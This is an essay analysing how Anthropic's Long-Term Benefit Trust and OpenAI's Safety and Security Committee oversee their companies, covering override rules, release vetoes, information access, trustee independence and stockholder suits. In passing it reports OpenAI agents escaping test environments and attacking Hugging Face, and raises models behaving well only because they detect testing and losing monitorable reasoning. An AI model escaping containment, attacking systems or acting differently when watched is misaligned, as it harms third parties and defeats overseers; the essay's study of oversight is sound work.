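There are good reasons to want some override. Four or five trustees who elect their own successors could become incompetent or fall under the influence of a government or a rival, and without an override nobody could replace them. Employees know the company better than distant investors do, and many joined it because they worried about AI. Those who have pledged stock to charity will not keep the money, although they may still want to maximize the stock's value for the causes they support.

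The trustees are most likely to face an override after they have done something the founders strongly oppose, such as replacing directors to stop a release. In OpenAI's crisis, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's staff might do the same, and on thezvi's reading they could help overrule the trustees by voting rather than threatening to resign. Requiring the consent of somebody outside the company for an override would still deal with incompetent trustees, without leaving the decision to the people they oversee.

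The Trust could also lose its influence in less direct ways. A merger could eliminate its shares, but the board would have to approve the merger, so four united Trust directors could block it. Someone else might acquire the Class T stock. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. That limits what the new holder's directors could lawfully do, but the balancing duty leaves much to their judgement.

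### When the founders' share lapses

The founders' extra votes pass to ordinary stockholders when fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC, according to the founders' letter that Vonk describes. Libnanews reports that the number of eligible founders must first stay below three for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, so the process lasts about eighteen months in total. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

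After that, Class A stockholders decide general matters and elect the three directors whom the founders used to control. The Trust keeps its right to elect the other four, and Class E expires together with Class F, according to thezvi. If the founders and employees have the only override, that override expires too. But the Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment, according to Libnanews, so there may still be a way to change the Trust.

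The Trust would then be the strongest single force in the company, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from that point. But five of the seven founders have to leave first, which Vonk suggests could take five years or thirty. By thezvi's estimate, that will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. The Trust would therefore make its hardest decisions while the founders' share was still in force, so anyone judging its independence should give the present rules far more weight than the later ones.

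A waiting period like the founders' 450 days could improve the override. If a vote to overrule the Trust took effect only after a similar delay, the trustees would stay in office long enough to explain their position publicly and use their remaining powers. A quick override would let the founders settle the dispute before most people outside the company knew about it.

### What the Committee can halt

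Unlike the Trust, OpenAI's Committee can veto releases, including those that the company's own risk rules would permit. Managers therefore cannot overturn a veto by pointing out that a model passed every test.

The main uncertainty is what counts as a release. Companies sometimes give a new model to selected customers months before they offer it to everyone. Anthropic's founders, for instance, cite a model that they first held back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. A developer could describe access for fifty partner companies as a test, even if those companies used the model for real work. It can also be unclear whether a release includes an upgrade to a product already on sale, or a tool that lets an existing model act on a customer's computer systems. The power to halt a release is much stronger if the Committee, rather than management, decides what counts as one.

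Training and internal use are harder to count as a "release". A company can train a model, store it on its own servers and let its staff use it without releasing anything. During that period, someone could steal the model, or it could do damage with whatever access the staff had given it.

The Committee does have some influence over these earlier stages, because its power to require safeguards may extend to how the company trains and uses its models. If managers refused those safeguards, the Committee could threaten to block the model's release until they complied. A company that has spent heavily on a model and needs to sell it would take that threat seriously.

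A developer would take the threat of a halted release less seriously if it could profit from the model without selling it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that succeeded in this could get much of a model's value by having it build the next one. The Committee could then halt the release without affecting the most consequential use of the model. Giving the Committee written authority over internal use and large training runs would close this gap, and would be much easier to agree on before a dispute than during one.

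### Who could reverse the Committee

The Committee belongs to the Foundation, so the board of OpenAI Group, the commercial company, has no authority over it and cannot dissolve it or change its members. If the board ignored a halt ordered by the Committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. The directors would also have little lawful reason to ignore a halt, because they must consider only the mission on safety questions. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, this duty is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the directors cannot waive it without a stockholder vote.

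The Foundation's full board is in a stronger position, because it created the Committee. If the Committee halted a model that most of the other Foundation directors wanted to release, those directors could try to overrule the Committee directly, rewrite its powers or replace its members.

Letting the full board overrule the Committee directly would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. Those commitments required a Committee that could halt releases, and a halt that the board could cancel by an ordinary vote would be little more than a recommendation. Rewriting the Committee's powers would be slower and more visible, because OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before making any material change to them.

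Replacing the members looks like the easiest way to overrule the Committee, because the attorneys general have no say in who they are. A board could leave the Committee's powers unchanged and appoint people who would lift the halt. That would probably cause a scandal in the middle of a dispute, but it might attract little notice a few months earlier, when some members' terms came up for renewal. A rule against removing Committee members during a halt, except for misconduct, would deal with the most blatant cases. Fixed terms would help with the others.

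Some of OpenAI's directors sit on both boards, so many of the people deciding whether to reverse the Committee would also be responsible for the business it had just delayed. At Anthropic, no trustee sits on the board, and overruling the Trust appears to take a vote of founders and staff. Far fewer people would have to agree to an override at OpenAI, although its promises to public officials make an override harder to carry out.

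### Power over directors or power over releases

Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch. If its current directors supported the launch, the Trust would have to remove at least one of them, find a willing replacement with no financial conflict, and hope that the new director agreed with the trustees. For the seventh seat, the nominating committee would also have to consent. The Trust left Kreps's seat empty for months, while a launch decision may take only a few days.

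Removing a director over one model is also such a drastic step that managers may reasonably assume the trustees will not do it, and trustees who never intend to use a power get little influence from having it.

Directors deal with everything the company does. They can ask about training, security, internal use, budgets and the choice of chief executive, and they can act years before a model is ready for release. Managers who know that four directors could dismiss them have a reason to settle safety disputes early, even if nobody threatens a vote. This influence could be considerable, though outsiders would find it difficult to see.

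Anthropic has sometimes played down the Trust's power. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same could not happen at Anthropic, TIME reported. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Israel had a strong case then, when the Trust could elect one of five directors. With four of seven, Hadfield is right about the formal powers, since those four could dismiss the chief executive by a one-vote majority if they voted together. The founders' possible override makes it less certain that the dismissal would last.

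A veto over releases is much more precise. The Committee can object to one model, explain what would change its mind and leave the rest of the business alone. A two-week delay is a modest step, so members can use the power without starting a fight over who runs the company, and managers have to allow for a veto at every launch.

The disadvantage is that the Committee decides when the pressure to approve is highest, because by the time a release reaches it, the company has paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers. Members who approve one release after another also have no obvious occasion to ask whether the company should be training such models at all.

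Power over directors has greater potential than a veto over releases, because whoever controls a board can adopt any safeguard, including that veto. In an ordinary month, though, the veto is more likely to make a difference. OpenAI's Foundation has both powers, since its board chooses the company's directors and its Committee can halt releases. But the same small board decides who exercises each power. Anthropic could let its trustees delay a release for a limited time, perhaps thirty days, while the directors they chose called a vote. That would make up for much of the slowness of the trustees' present power and still leave the final decision with the board.

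## What the overseers get to know

Managers at both companies know far more about a new model than the people who oversee them. The managers commission the tests, see the results first and decide what goes into a briefing. How far the overseers can catch up depends on whether they can learn about risks in other ways.

Overseers can learn about the firm in five main ways: through briefings from managers, a right to demand documents, staff and advisers of their own, employees who come to them directly, and outside evaluators who share their findings.

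| Route | The Committee at OpenAI | The Trust at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Briefings by management | Promised for major releases, with regular technical reports | Advance notice of certain actions; other briefings unclear |
| Documents on demand | The chair gets what the commercial company's board gets; any wider right is unclear | Unclear |
| Own staff and advisers | A right to reasonable help from the company, but no public sign of dedicated staff | Unclear |
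| Contact with employees | Promised, with representatives of the safety and security teams | Unclear |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Published reports; private access unclear | Published reports; private access unclear |

### What reaches the Committee

In September 2024 OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the Committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The Committee would receive regular technical assessments of current and future models, and reports on how models behaved after release. Managers produce or approve nearly all of this material. OpenAI also promised regular contact with the safety and security teams. This could reveal more, because a researcher can answer questions that managers would rather avoid. But the promise covered only "representatives" of those teams, and managers may choose them.

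The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) added a firmer right. The Committee's chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the commercial company's board, but he may attend every meeting of the board and its committees. He must receive everything the company regularly gives the directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety and security. This ensures that he knows as much as the directors, but if managers keep something from them, he won't learn of it either.

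The Committee's best tool for getting information may be its power over releases. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Committee had often asked for more data before a final review, and that these requests had delayed models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, drew attention to the testimony. A company that wants to launch has a strong incentive to answer such requests quickly. This leverage is weaker before a model is ready for release, and the Committee has to know enough to ask.

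The campaign could not establish whether anyone told the Committee about earlier escapes from test environments before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What reaches the Trust

Much less is public about the Trust. The company's charter guarantees the trustees certain advance notices, and they presumably also see any risk assessment that needs their approval. Anthropic describes the trustees as advising the board and leadership on AI's benefits and risks, which implies regular conversations but not a right to any particular information. The private trust agreement may also let them demand documents or hire advisers.

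The directors the Trust elects have a stronger right to information than the Trust itself. Delaware law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. Stockholders have a narrower right of inspection, which the Trust could presumably use because it holds a share. But companies often contest inspection demands, and a launch could be over long before a court ruled.

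It is less clear how much the directors can tell the trustees. They have to keep company information confidential, even from the people who elected them. Delaware courts have sometimes let a director share information with the investor who put them on the board, but the Trust is an unusual stockholder, so the same reasoning may not apply. This matters because the trustees' main power is choosing directors, and they can hardly judge whether to replace one without knowing what that director knew. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a rule that lets the Trust's directors share safety information with the trustees.

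### What OpenAI's board did not know before November 2023

Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he had made it very hard for them to oversee the company. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript.

Toner said that the board members had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to her, he gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

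The ChatGPT story is probably the least serious of these, though the most memorable. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, few people expected it to become so popular, and boards don't normally approve every product. Wrong information about safety processes does more damage, because a director who believes a review has taken place has no reason to ask for one.

Toner called Altman, the chief executive, the board's "main conduit to the company". In October 2023 two executives went around him and told the directors about experiences with him that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They also sent screenshots and other documents. By Toner's account, people inside the company had relevant evidence that the board did not see until that month.

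Testimony in Musk's lawsuit partly supports Toner's account. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). He wrote it before Altman's dismissal, so it was not an attempt to justify the decision afterwards. But the memo doesn't confirm Toner's particular claims, and Sutskever later regretted his part in the affair.

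Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked an expert witness to assume that this had happened, and the witness said that no board could accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, responded to Toner's interview by saying he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He did not address her specific claims but cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust with Altman, not concerns about product safety.

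Taylor's answer and Toner's complaint are compatible, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive who misinforms it, including about safety, without believing that any product is dangerous. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement accusing Altman of a lack of candour accurately described the directors' reasons. But the published summary doesn't settle whether those reasons were correct. The full report might, but OpenAI did not release it, as Toner and her fellow former director Tasha McCauley pointed out.

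### The letter of October 2026

Three years later, a letter to the Committee raised the question of whether employees still felt able to speak. The week before, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that employees had until then been free to disagree openly, and that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. They worried that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to do either.

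Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post, in which he added that talking to METR was his job.

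Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denied it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter gives a different explanation for Wang's case, saying that she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

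OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the three were dismissed for raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

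Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect and may have evidence that it can't publish, while the three former employees have an incentive to present their conduct in the best light. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the remaining staff may be unsure which conversations with outsiders are safe, and cautious people will then have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues asked for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. That seems sensible whoever is right about the dismissals, and it would also help OpenAI enforce its policies.

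The Committee is better placed than the public to judge the case because it could examine confidential evidence and question both sides. The letter had gone to the Committee, but the research leaders did not mention any such review in their reply.

In the letter, the three also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. Researchers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but the three warned that it was becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI agreed that preserving this ability required a commitment from the whole industry. If the company's own researchers can no longer follow a model's reasoning, they can't report on it to the Committee.

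### The people who write the assessments

The quality of even a frank briefing depends on the staff work behind it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over its responsibilities, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cyber risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

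An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying the company had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's outlet published the denial, admitted it should have asked for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Both sides agree that senior staff divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists.

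The new arrangement could work well. A biological risk specialist who sits with the people building the safeguards may notice more than someone in a separate team. Jain can still combine the findings, though much of that work then falls to her. Some dangers cross subjects, as when a model's hacking ability makes it easier to steal a model with dangerous biological knowledge. If nobody assesses the subjects together, the Committee may receive several reassuring reports and no warning of these dangers.

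OpenAI had made a similar change before. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left, and said it was spreading the work across the company. The team had studied how to control much more capable AI. Reorganisations are normal in a growing company, but they can leave an overseer without a familiar person to ask, and with reports in a new format that are hard to compare with the old ones.

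Giving the Committee a right to hear about such changes in advance would be a small burden for OpenAI. The head of safety could also report to the Committee as well as to management, so that managers couldn't replace that person without the Committee's knowledge. Many companies have their head of internal audit report this way.

### Getting around the managers

Overseers can miss a danger even when managers don't lie. Someone has to decide which test results belong in a briefing, and a manager who believes in the model will be inclined to treat an odd result as noise. Sometimes managers don't know about the danger either. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took a week to notice that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. Overseers who hear only from management can't tell these cases from deliberate concealment.

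A list of events that staff must always report would deal with part of the problem. Operators of American nuclear plants already have to notify the regulator of specified events within hours. An AI developer's list could include an agent getting onto the internet without permission, so that staff would report it even if their manager thought it was trivial.

Employees also need a protected way to raise concerns that are not on any list. US law requires listed companies to let employees send accounting complaints to the board's audit committee confidentially and anonymously. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to have an anonymous process for reporting catastrophic risks and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. Kolter should see these reports because he receives what the company regularly gives its directors. Anthropic's trustees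 are not directors, so the law doesn't guarantee that they will see them. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't protect conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR.

OpenAI created an anonymous hotline in March 2024 but did not specify in its announcement who would read the reports. A hotline protects specialists less than other employees, because only a few people may know about a particular test result and managers can often guess who reported it. Regular meetings between the Committee and safety staff, without managers present, might work better. If everyone on a team attends in turn, nobody stands out for having spoken to the Committee.

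The Committee's members have other jobs, so they need staff to follow up on what they hear. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A year earlier, Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, who later co-signed the campaign's report, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that he was cautiously optimistic about the Committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

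Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the employees, research access and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the Committee has no staff, the Foundation's directors could get it some, although most of them also sit on the company's board.

The Foundation would do better to hire its own technical specialists than to borrow employees, who would have to return to the managers they had been checking. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so it could afford ten specialists at $1 million each with at most 1% of that budget.

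Even a small secretariat could compare a briefing with the raw test results and repeat a test that looked doubtful. It could also check whether managers had introduced the safeguards they promised at the last release. Part-time directors can't do much of this themselves. Trusting more people with the company's secrets would raise the risk of leaks, but vetting the staff and limiting what they can copy would reduce that risk.

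### What confidentiality costs the public

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the Committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later he testified that it had formally requested two delays. The public learned of these requests because Musk had sued OpenAI, and still knows little about when or why the Committee made them.

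Some secrecy is justified. A published account of why a model was dangerous could help someone misuse it, and managers may be less frank with overseers who might publish what they hear. But if overseers never publish anything, outsiders can't tell careful work from routine approval. The company can still cite its overseers as a reason to trust its releases, and overseers who approve everything risk little embarrassment.

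Outsiders also lack the documents that define the Committee's role. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish both the 2024 board resolution that sets out the Committee's authority and the contract that gives it the right to approve the company's safety decisions. At least one public official, the California Attorney General, is due to receive the contract. If Anthropic published its trust agreement, outsiders could see which information the trustees are entitled to.

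The memorandum requires public reports on OpenAI's progress towards its mission at least once a year, but the commercial company writes them. The Committee could publish its own short report on how many releases it reviewed, how often it asked for more data and how often it delayed a launch. Those figures would be of little use to a rival or an attacker. The Committee could explain individual decisions a year or two later, once the company had fixed the weaknesses involved.

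## How independent the overseers are of management

Overseers who learn of a danger still have to be willing to act on it. Formal independence means having no job at the firm and no financial stake in it, which outsiders can check from a list of posts and shareholdings. Independence in practice means being willing to refuse something managers badly want. People can observe this only during a dispute, so most infer it from formal independence.

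Directors with ties to a firm can still act against its management. Four OpenAI directors voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and two of them had ties that would have raised doubts about their independence. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder and an employee. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, whose chatbot app, Poe, gave users access to OpenAI's models. D'Angelo kept his seat when Altman returned, and he joined the Safety and Security Committee when the board created it.

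### Tests of independence

Under Nasdaq's rules, a listed company's director does not count as independent if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for work other than board service. The rules also exclude close relatives of executives and people who run businesses with large dealings with the company. The board itself must then decide that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

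Under Nasdaq's rules, owning shares does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent. The rules exist to protect investors from managers, and a director with a large holding has a good reason to stop managers from wasting money. But the same holding gives an overseer who is meant to protect the public a reason to approve a profitable but dangerous release.

Delaware courts assess independence for each director and each decision. In a 2003 case, two Stanford professors on the board of the software company Oracle had to decide whether the company should pursue claims against its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other directors. The professors had no money at stake, but the judge refused to treat them as independent because some of the accused had close ties to Stanford, including as donors. A year later, in a case about Martha Stewart's company, the Delaware Supreme Court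 held that friendship and a shared social circle were not enough to show that directors lacked independence.

Delaware's legislature made the courts' approach less demanding in 2025. In disputes over transactions that involve a conflict of interest, judges must now generally presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence rules. Courts would rarely review a decision to release a model, because a stockholder would first have to sue over it.

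Anthropic's rule for its trustees is stricter about money than either test. Trustees may not buy or hold the company's shares, and their pay cannot depend on its profits or on anything it does, according to Financial Express. But the rule as reported does not cover friendships, past work or future jobs.

### What trustees earn

Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, receives another $25,000. Trustees earn the same whether or not a model launches. The fee is large enough that some might not want to lose it, but the other trustees, not management, decide whether a trustee keeps it.

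Anthropic also paid the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Fees for five trustees and a chair would have come to about $1.5 million over that period, so most of the money probably went on other things, such as lawyers or advisers. The Trust depends on the company for this money. Fixing the sum several years ahead would stop managers from using it as leverage in a dispute.

Shah will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, the company's new charitable fund. The fund holds about 6.5% of the company, worth roughly $100 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing. Shah doesn't own these shares himself, so managing them doesn't break the rule against holding shares. But a halted launch could lower the share price and leave the fund with less to give away. The judge in the Oracle case took a similar tie seriously,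 even though the professors stood to gain nothing personally from donations to Stanford. Anthropic could avoid the problem by choosing fund managers who are not trustees.

The rule also doesn't cover what trustees do after they leave. Cuéllar left after about seven months as a trustee to take a job at Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, trustees who hope to work for a company have a reason not to annoy its managers, and outsiders can't tell which trustees have that hope. Governments often make departing officials wait a year or two before they join a company they supervised. Applying the same wait to trustees would remove most of this doubt, though Anthropic would lose a few good hires.

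### Shares held by the Trust's directors

The ban on shares applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Financial Express reported that all three Trust-elected directors in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus held stock or rights to it. The table shows the value of their holdings at $88.91 a share, which Zinner gives as the closing price on 20 November.

| Director | Shares, including stock units | Approximate value | Further purchase under consideration in October |
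| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $0.8 million | Up to $300 million, by a charitable fund he set up |
| Chris Liddell | 9,410 | $0.8 million | Up to $3 million, through a family trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $15.7 million | None |

Narasimhan's stake is mostly an investment, not pay for his board work. A company that he and his wife own bought about $10 million of preferred stock, according to Financial Express. He and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing, so everyone on it had a financial interest in the company's success.

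These sums matter less to rich people than they would to most of us. If a delayed launch cut the share price by 5%, Liddell and Hastings would each lose about $42,000 on the shares in the table, and Narasimhan about $780,000. Delaware's courts would ask whether the loss was material to that particular person, and $42,000 surely isn't material to a co-founder of Netflix. Shareholders would also suffer if a model caused a disaster, which gives these directors some reason for caution. But the loss from a delay is certain, while the disaster might never happen, or might mostly harm people who own no shares.

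Non-employee directors' financial interest in Anthropic will grow. Under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, they will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock starting at the 2027 annual meeting, so about three quarters of their basic pay will be in shares. Anthropic said in 2023 that paying directors in shares pushes them to put stockholders first. The policy also covers directors chosen by the Trust.

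Paying the four Trust-elected directors entirely in cash would cost Anthropic an extra $1.3 million a year. The company takes in that much in about ten minutes, based on the quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion that thezvi cites. If Anthropic prefers to pay in stock, it could at least bar these directors from selling it for ten years, so the share price on the day of a launch would matter much less to them.

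A director who owns no shares can still have a financial tie to the company. Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected to Anthropic's board before the listing, has no shares in her own name, but she is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds hold Anthropic stock.

### One set of people on two boards

OpenAI's Foundation supervises a company whose board consists largely of the Foundation's directors. In late 2025, after the economist Larry Summers resigned, the Foundation had eight directors. Seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, the Committee's chair.

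As a condition of the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general had required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, including the Committee's chair. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, so it had until late October 2026. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, and he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He and Kolter make two, the minimum, so OpenAI appears to have met the condition about seven weeks early. If either man leaves, the Foundation will fall short again.

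The requirement does not apply to the rest of the Committee. D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone were all on both boards in late 2025 and, unless that has changed, they make up three of the Committee's five members. As company directors, they may approve a sales plan and then, as Committee members, have to decide whether to hold back the model it depends on. They are legally required to consider only the mission on safety questions, but their knowledge of the plan could still influence them.

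One argument for the overlap is that Committee members who are also directors of the company can raise safety concerns long before a release comes up for approval. OpenAI could keep much of this benefit and reduce the conflict if one of the three gave up their seat on the company's board, since most of the Committee would then belong only to the Foundation.

### Paul Christiano's several roles

Christiano has worked for or overseen most of the institutions involved. He was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He became one of Anthropic's first trustees in 2023, then left for a US government post that involved evaluating advanced models. He remained a government adviser when he joined OpenAI's Committee, and promised to step aside from decisions where the two roles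 conflict.

Under Nasdaq's three-year limit, Christiano's old job at OpenAI would not count against his independence. His public views don't suggest much deference to management either. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, calling these subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

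His government role is a concern because officials who evaluate models learn the secrets of every developer that cooperates with them. Anthropic or Google might share less with a government office if one of its advisers helps to govern OpenAI. An adviser might also find it awkward to criticise a model that his own Committee had cleared. He can step aside from particular decisions, but he would still know any secrets he had learned.

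Recusal also has a drawback. If Christiano leaves the room when the Committee discusses a government test of an OpenAI model, the Committee loses its alignment specialist just when it has outside evidence to interpret. If he steps aside on the government's side instead, officials lose an expert on one of the most important developers. It therefore matters a good deal where the recusals apply, but his statement doesn't describe them.

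His defenders can point out that very few people have seen these problems from inside a developer, a trust and a government, so he is more likely than most to notice that managers have left out an important test. His reputation and career also don't depend on OpenAI, and he has already left one oversight body, so managers have to take seriously the possibility that he would resign and explain why.

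On balance the conflict looks real, but it is mostly a problem for the government and OpenAI's rivals. An overseer with another employer and strong public opinions is probably better able to stand up to OpenAI's managers than one who has neither.

### What the formal rules miss

Part-time service makes overseers more likely to approve what they review, even if they have no financial interest. Narasimhan runs Novartis, sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee and chairs its compensation committee. Shah runs an international health charity and chairs the Trust. An overseer with a vague doubt about a risk assessment has to find time to turn it into a definite objection, while approving the assessment takes no extra work.

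A seat also brings prestige and access, and people may speak up less to keep them. This pressure is stronger at OpenAI, because several of the people who choose the Committee's members also run or supervise the business. Anthropic's trustees don't need the managers' votes, but they may still want to stay on good terms with management because they find the company interesting and like its leaders.

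Shared beliefs may influence overseers the most, and no disclosure form would reveal them. Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier AI is unlikely to be offered a seat at either company, or to accept one. So overseers usually start out agreeing with management on the largest question, whether anyone should build it at all. This is partly unavoidable, since a trustee who opposed the whole business would vote against everything and soon have little say.

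The more useful distinction between overseers is whether they think a company should ever slow down alone. According to thezvi's account of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow development on its own and wants the whole industry to act. Christiano also wants national and international coordination, but he wrote that a developer can do a lot unilaterally, including slowing down when necessary. The trustees or the Foundation could ask candidates what evidence would make them vote to stop a release, and publish the answers before appointing anyone.

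### Expertise against independence

Anthropic has answered the criticism that the Trust is a governance body, not an AI safety body, by saying that AI's effects reach far beyond the laboratory. When it appointed Ben Bernanke, Anthropic said that it chose trustees for expertise "across a wide range of areas" and that his judgement would help it anticipate how advanced AI affects workers and economies. Kahn reported that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised Christopher Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs was on one of the teams that found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, a result few physicists had expected, so his scientific career is strong evidence of independence.

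The reply works fairly well for the Trust's main job of choosing directors, which calls for good judgement about people. It works less well for the risk assessments that the Trust must sometimes approve. A trustee reading one may have to decide whether a model behaved well in testing because it was safe or because it could tell it was being tested. A general scientific training helps, but the trustee would still need someone to explain how the tests could go wrong, and the people most able to do that work for Anthropic.

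Technical expertise can come with ties to management. Most people who understand the tests run on frontier models learned about them at a developer, or at a nonprofit that needs developers to give it access to their models. They have former colleagues in management and may want to work at a developer again. A board or committee that excludes them avoids those ties, but its members then rely on managers to tell them what the evidence means.

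Having only one specialist is also a problem, because the others tend to defer to that person, and if the specialist is recused, there may be nobody left who understands the question. Two specialists from different backgrounds could check each other's reasoning in front of the generalists. The Trust still had an empty seat after Stubbs joined, so it could appoint one alignment researcher without asking anyone to leave, and hire a second as an adviser.

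## Who can hold the overseers to account

An overseer who is independent of management can still do the job badly or stop doing it. Rules that keep managers from removing trustees also protect trustees who neglect their duties, so someone else needs the power to step in. If Anthropic's trustees never replaced a director, or OpenAI's Committee approved every model without reviewing it, the people who might act are stockholders, state attorneys general and, in rare cases, donors.

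### Stockholders

Delaware lets stockholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose. Section 367 of the state's corporation law restricts such suits to plaintiffs who together own at least 2% of the shares. For a listed company the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

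Anthropic's listing therefore changed who can sue. When investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, the required 2% stake was worth $19.3 billion. By the end of the first day's trading in November, its market value was about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A 2% stake was then worth $26 billion, but shareholders now need only $2 million in shares to sue. That was 20,583 shares at the day's closing price of $97.17, and twenty people with $100,000 each could reach it together. The listing probably made thousands of current and former employees paper millionaires, so a handful of them could sue if they thought the board had abandoned the mission.

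Winning would be much harder. Under section 365, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who read a risk assessment, questioned the people who wrote it and then approved a release that a stockholder considers reckless would almost certainly win. Directors who never asked for an assessment would be more likely to lose, so the law puts more pressure on a board's process than on the decision itself.

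Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest under section 365, so Narasimhan's $15.7 million holding would do little to help a plaintiff. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. A company can therefore protect its directors from paying damages, and a successful plaintiff would mostly get a court order.

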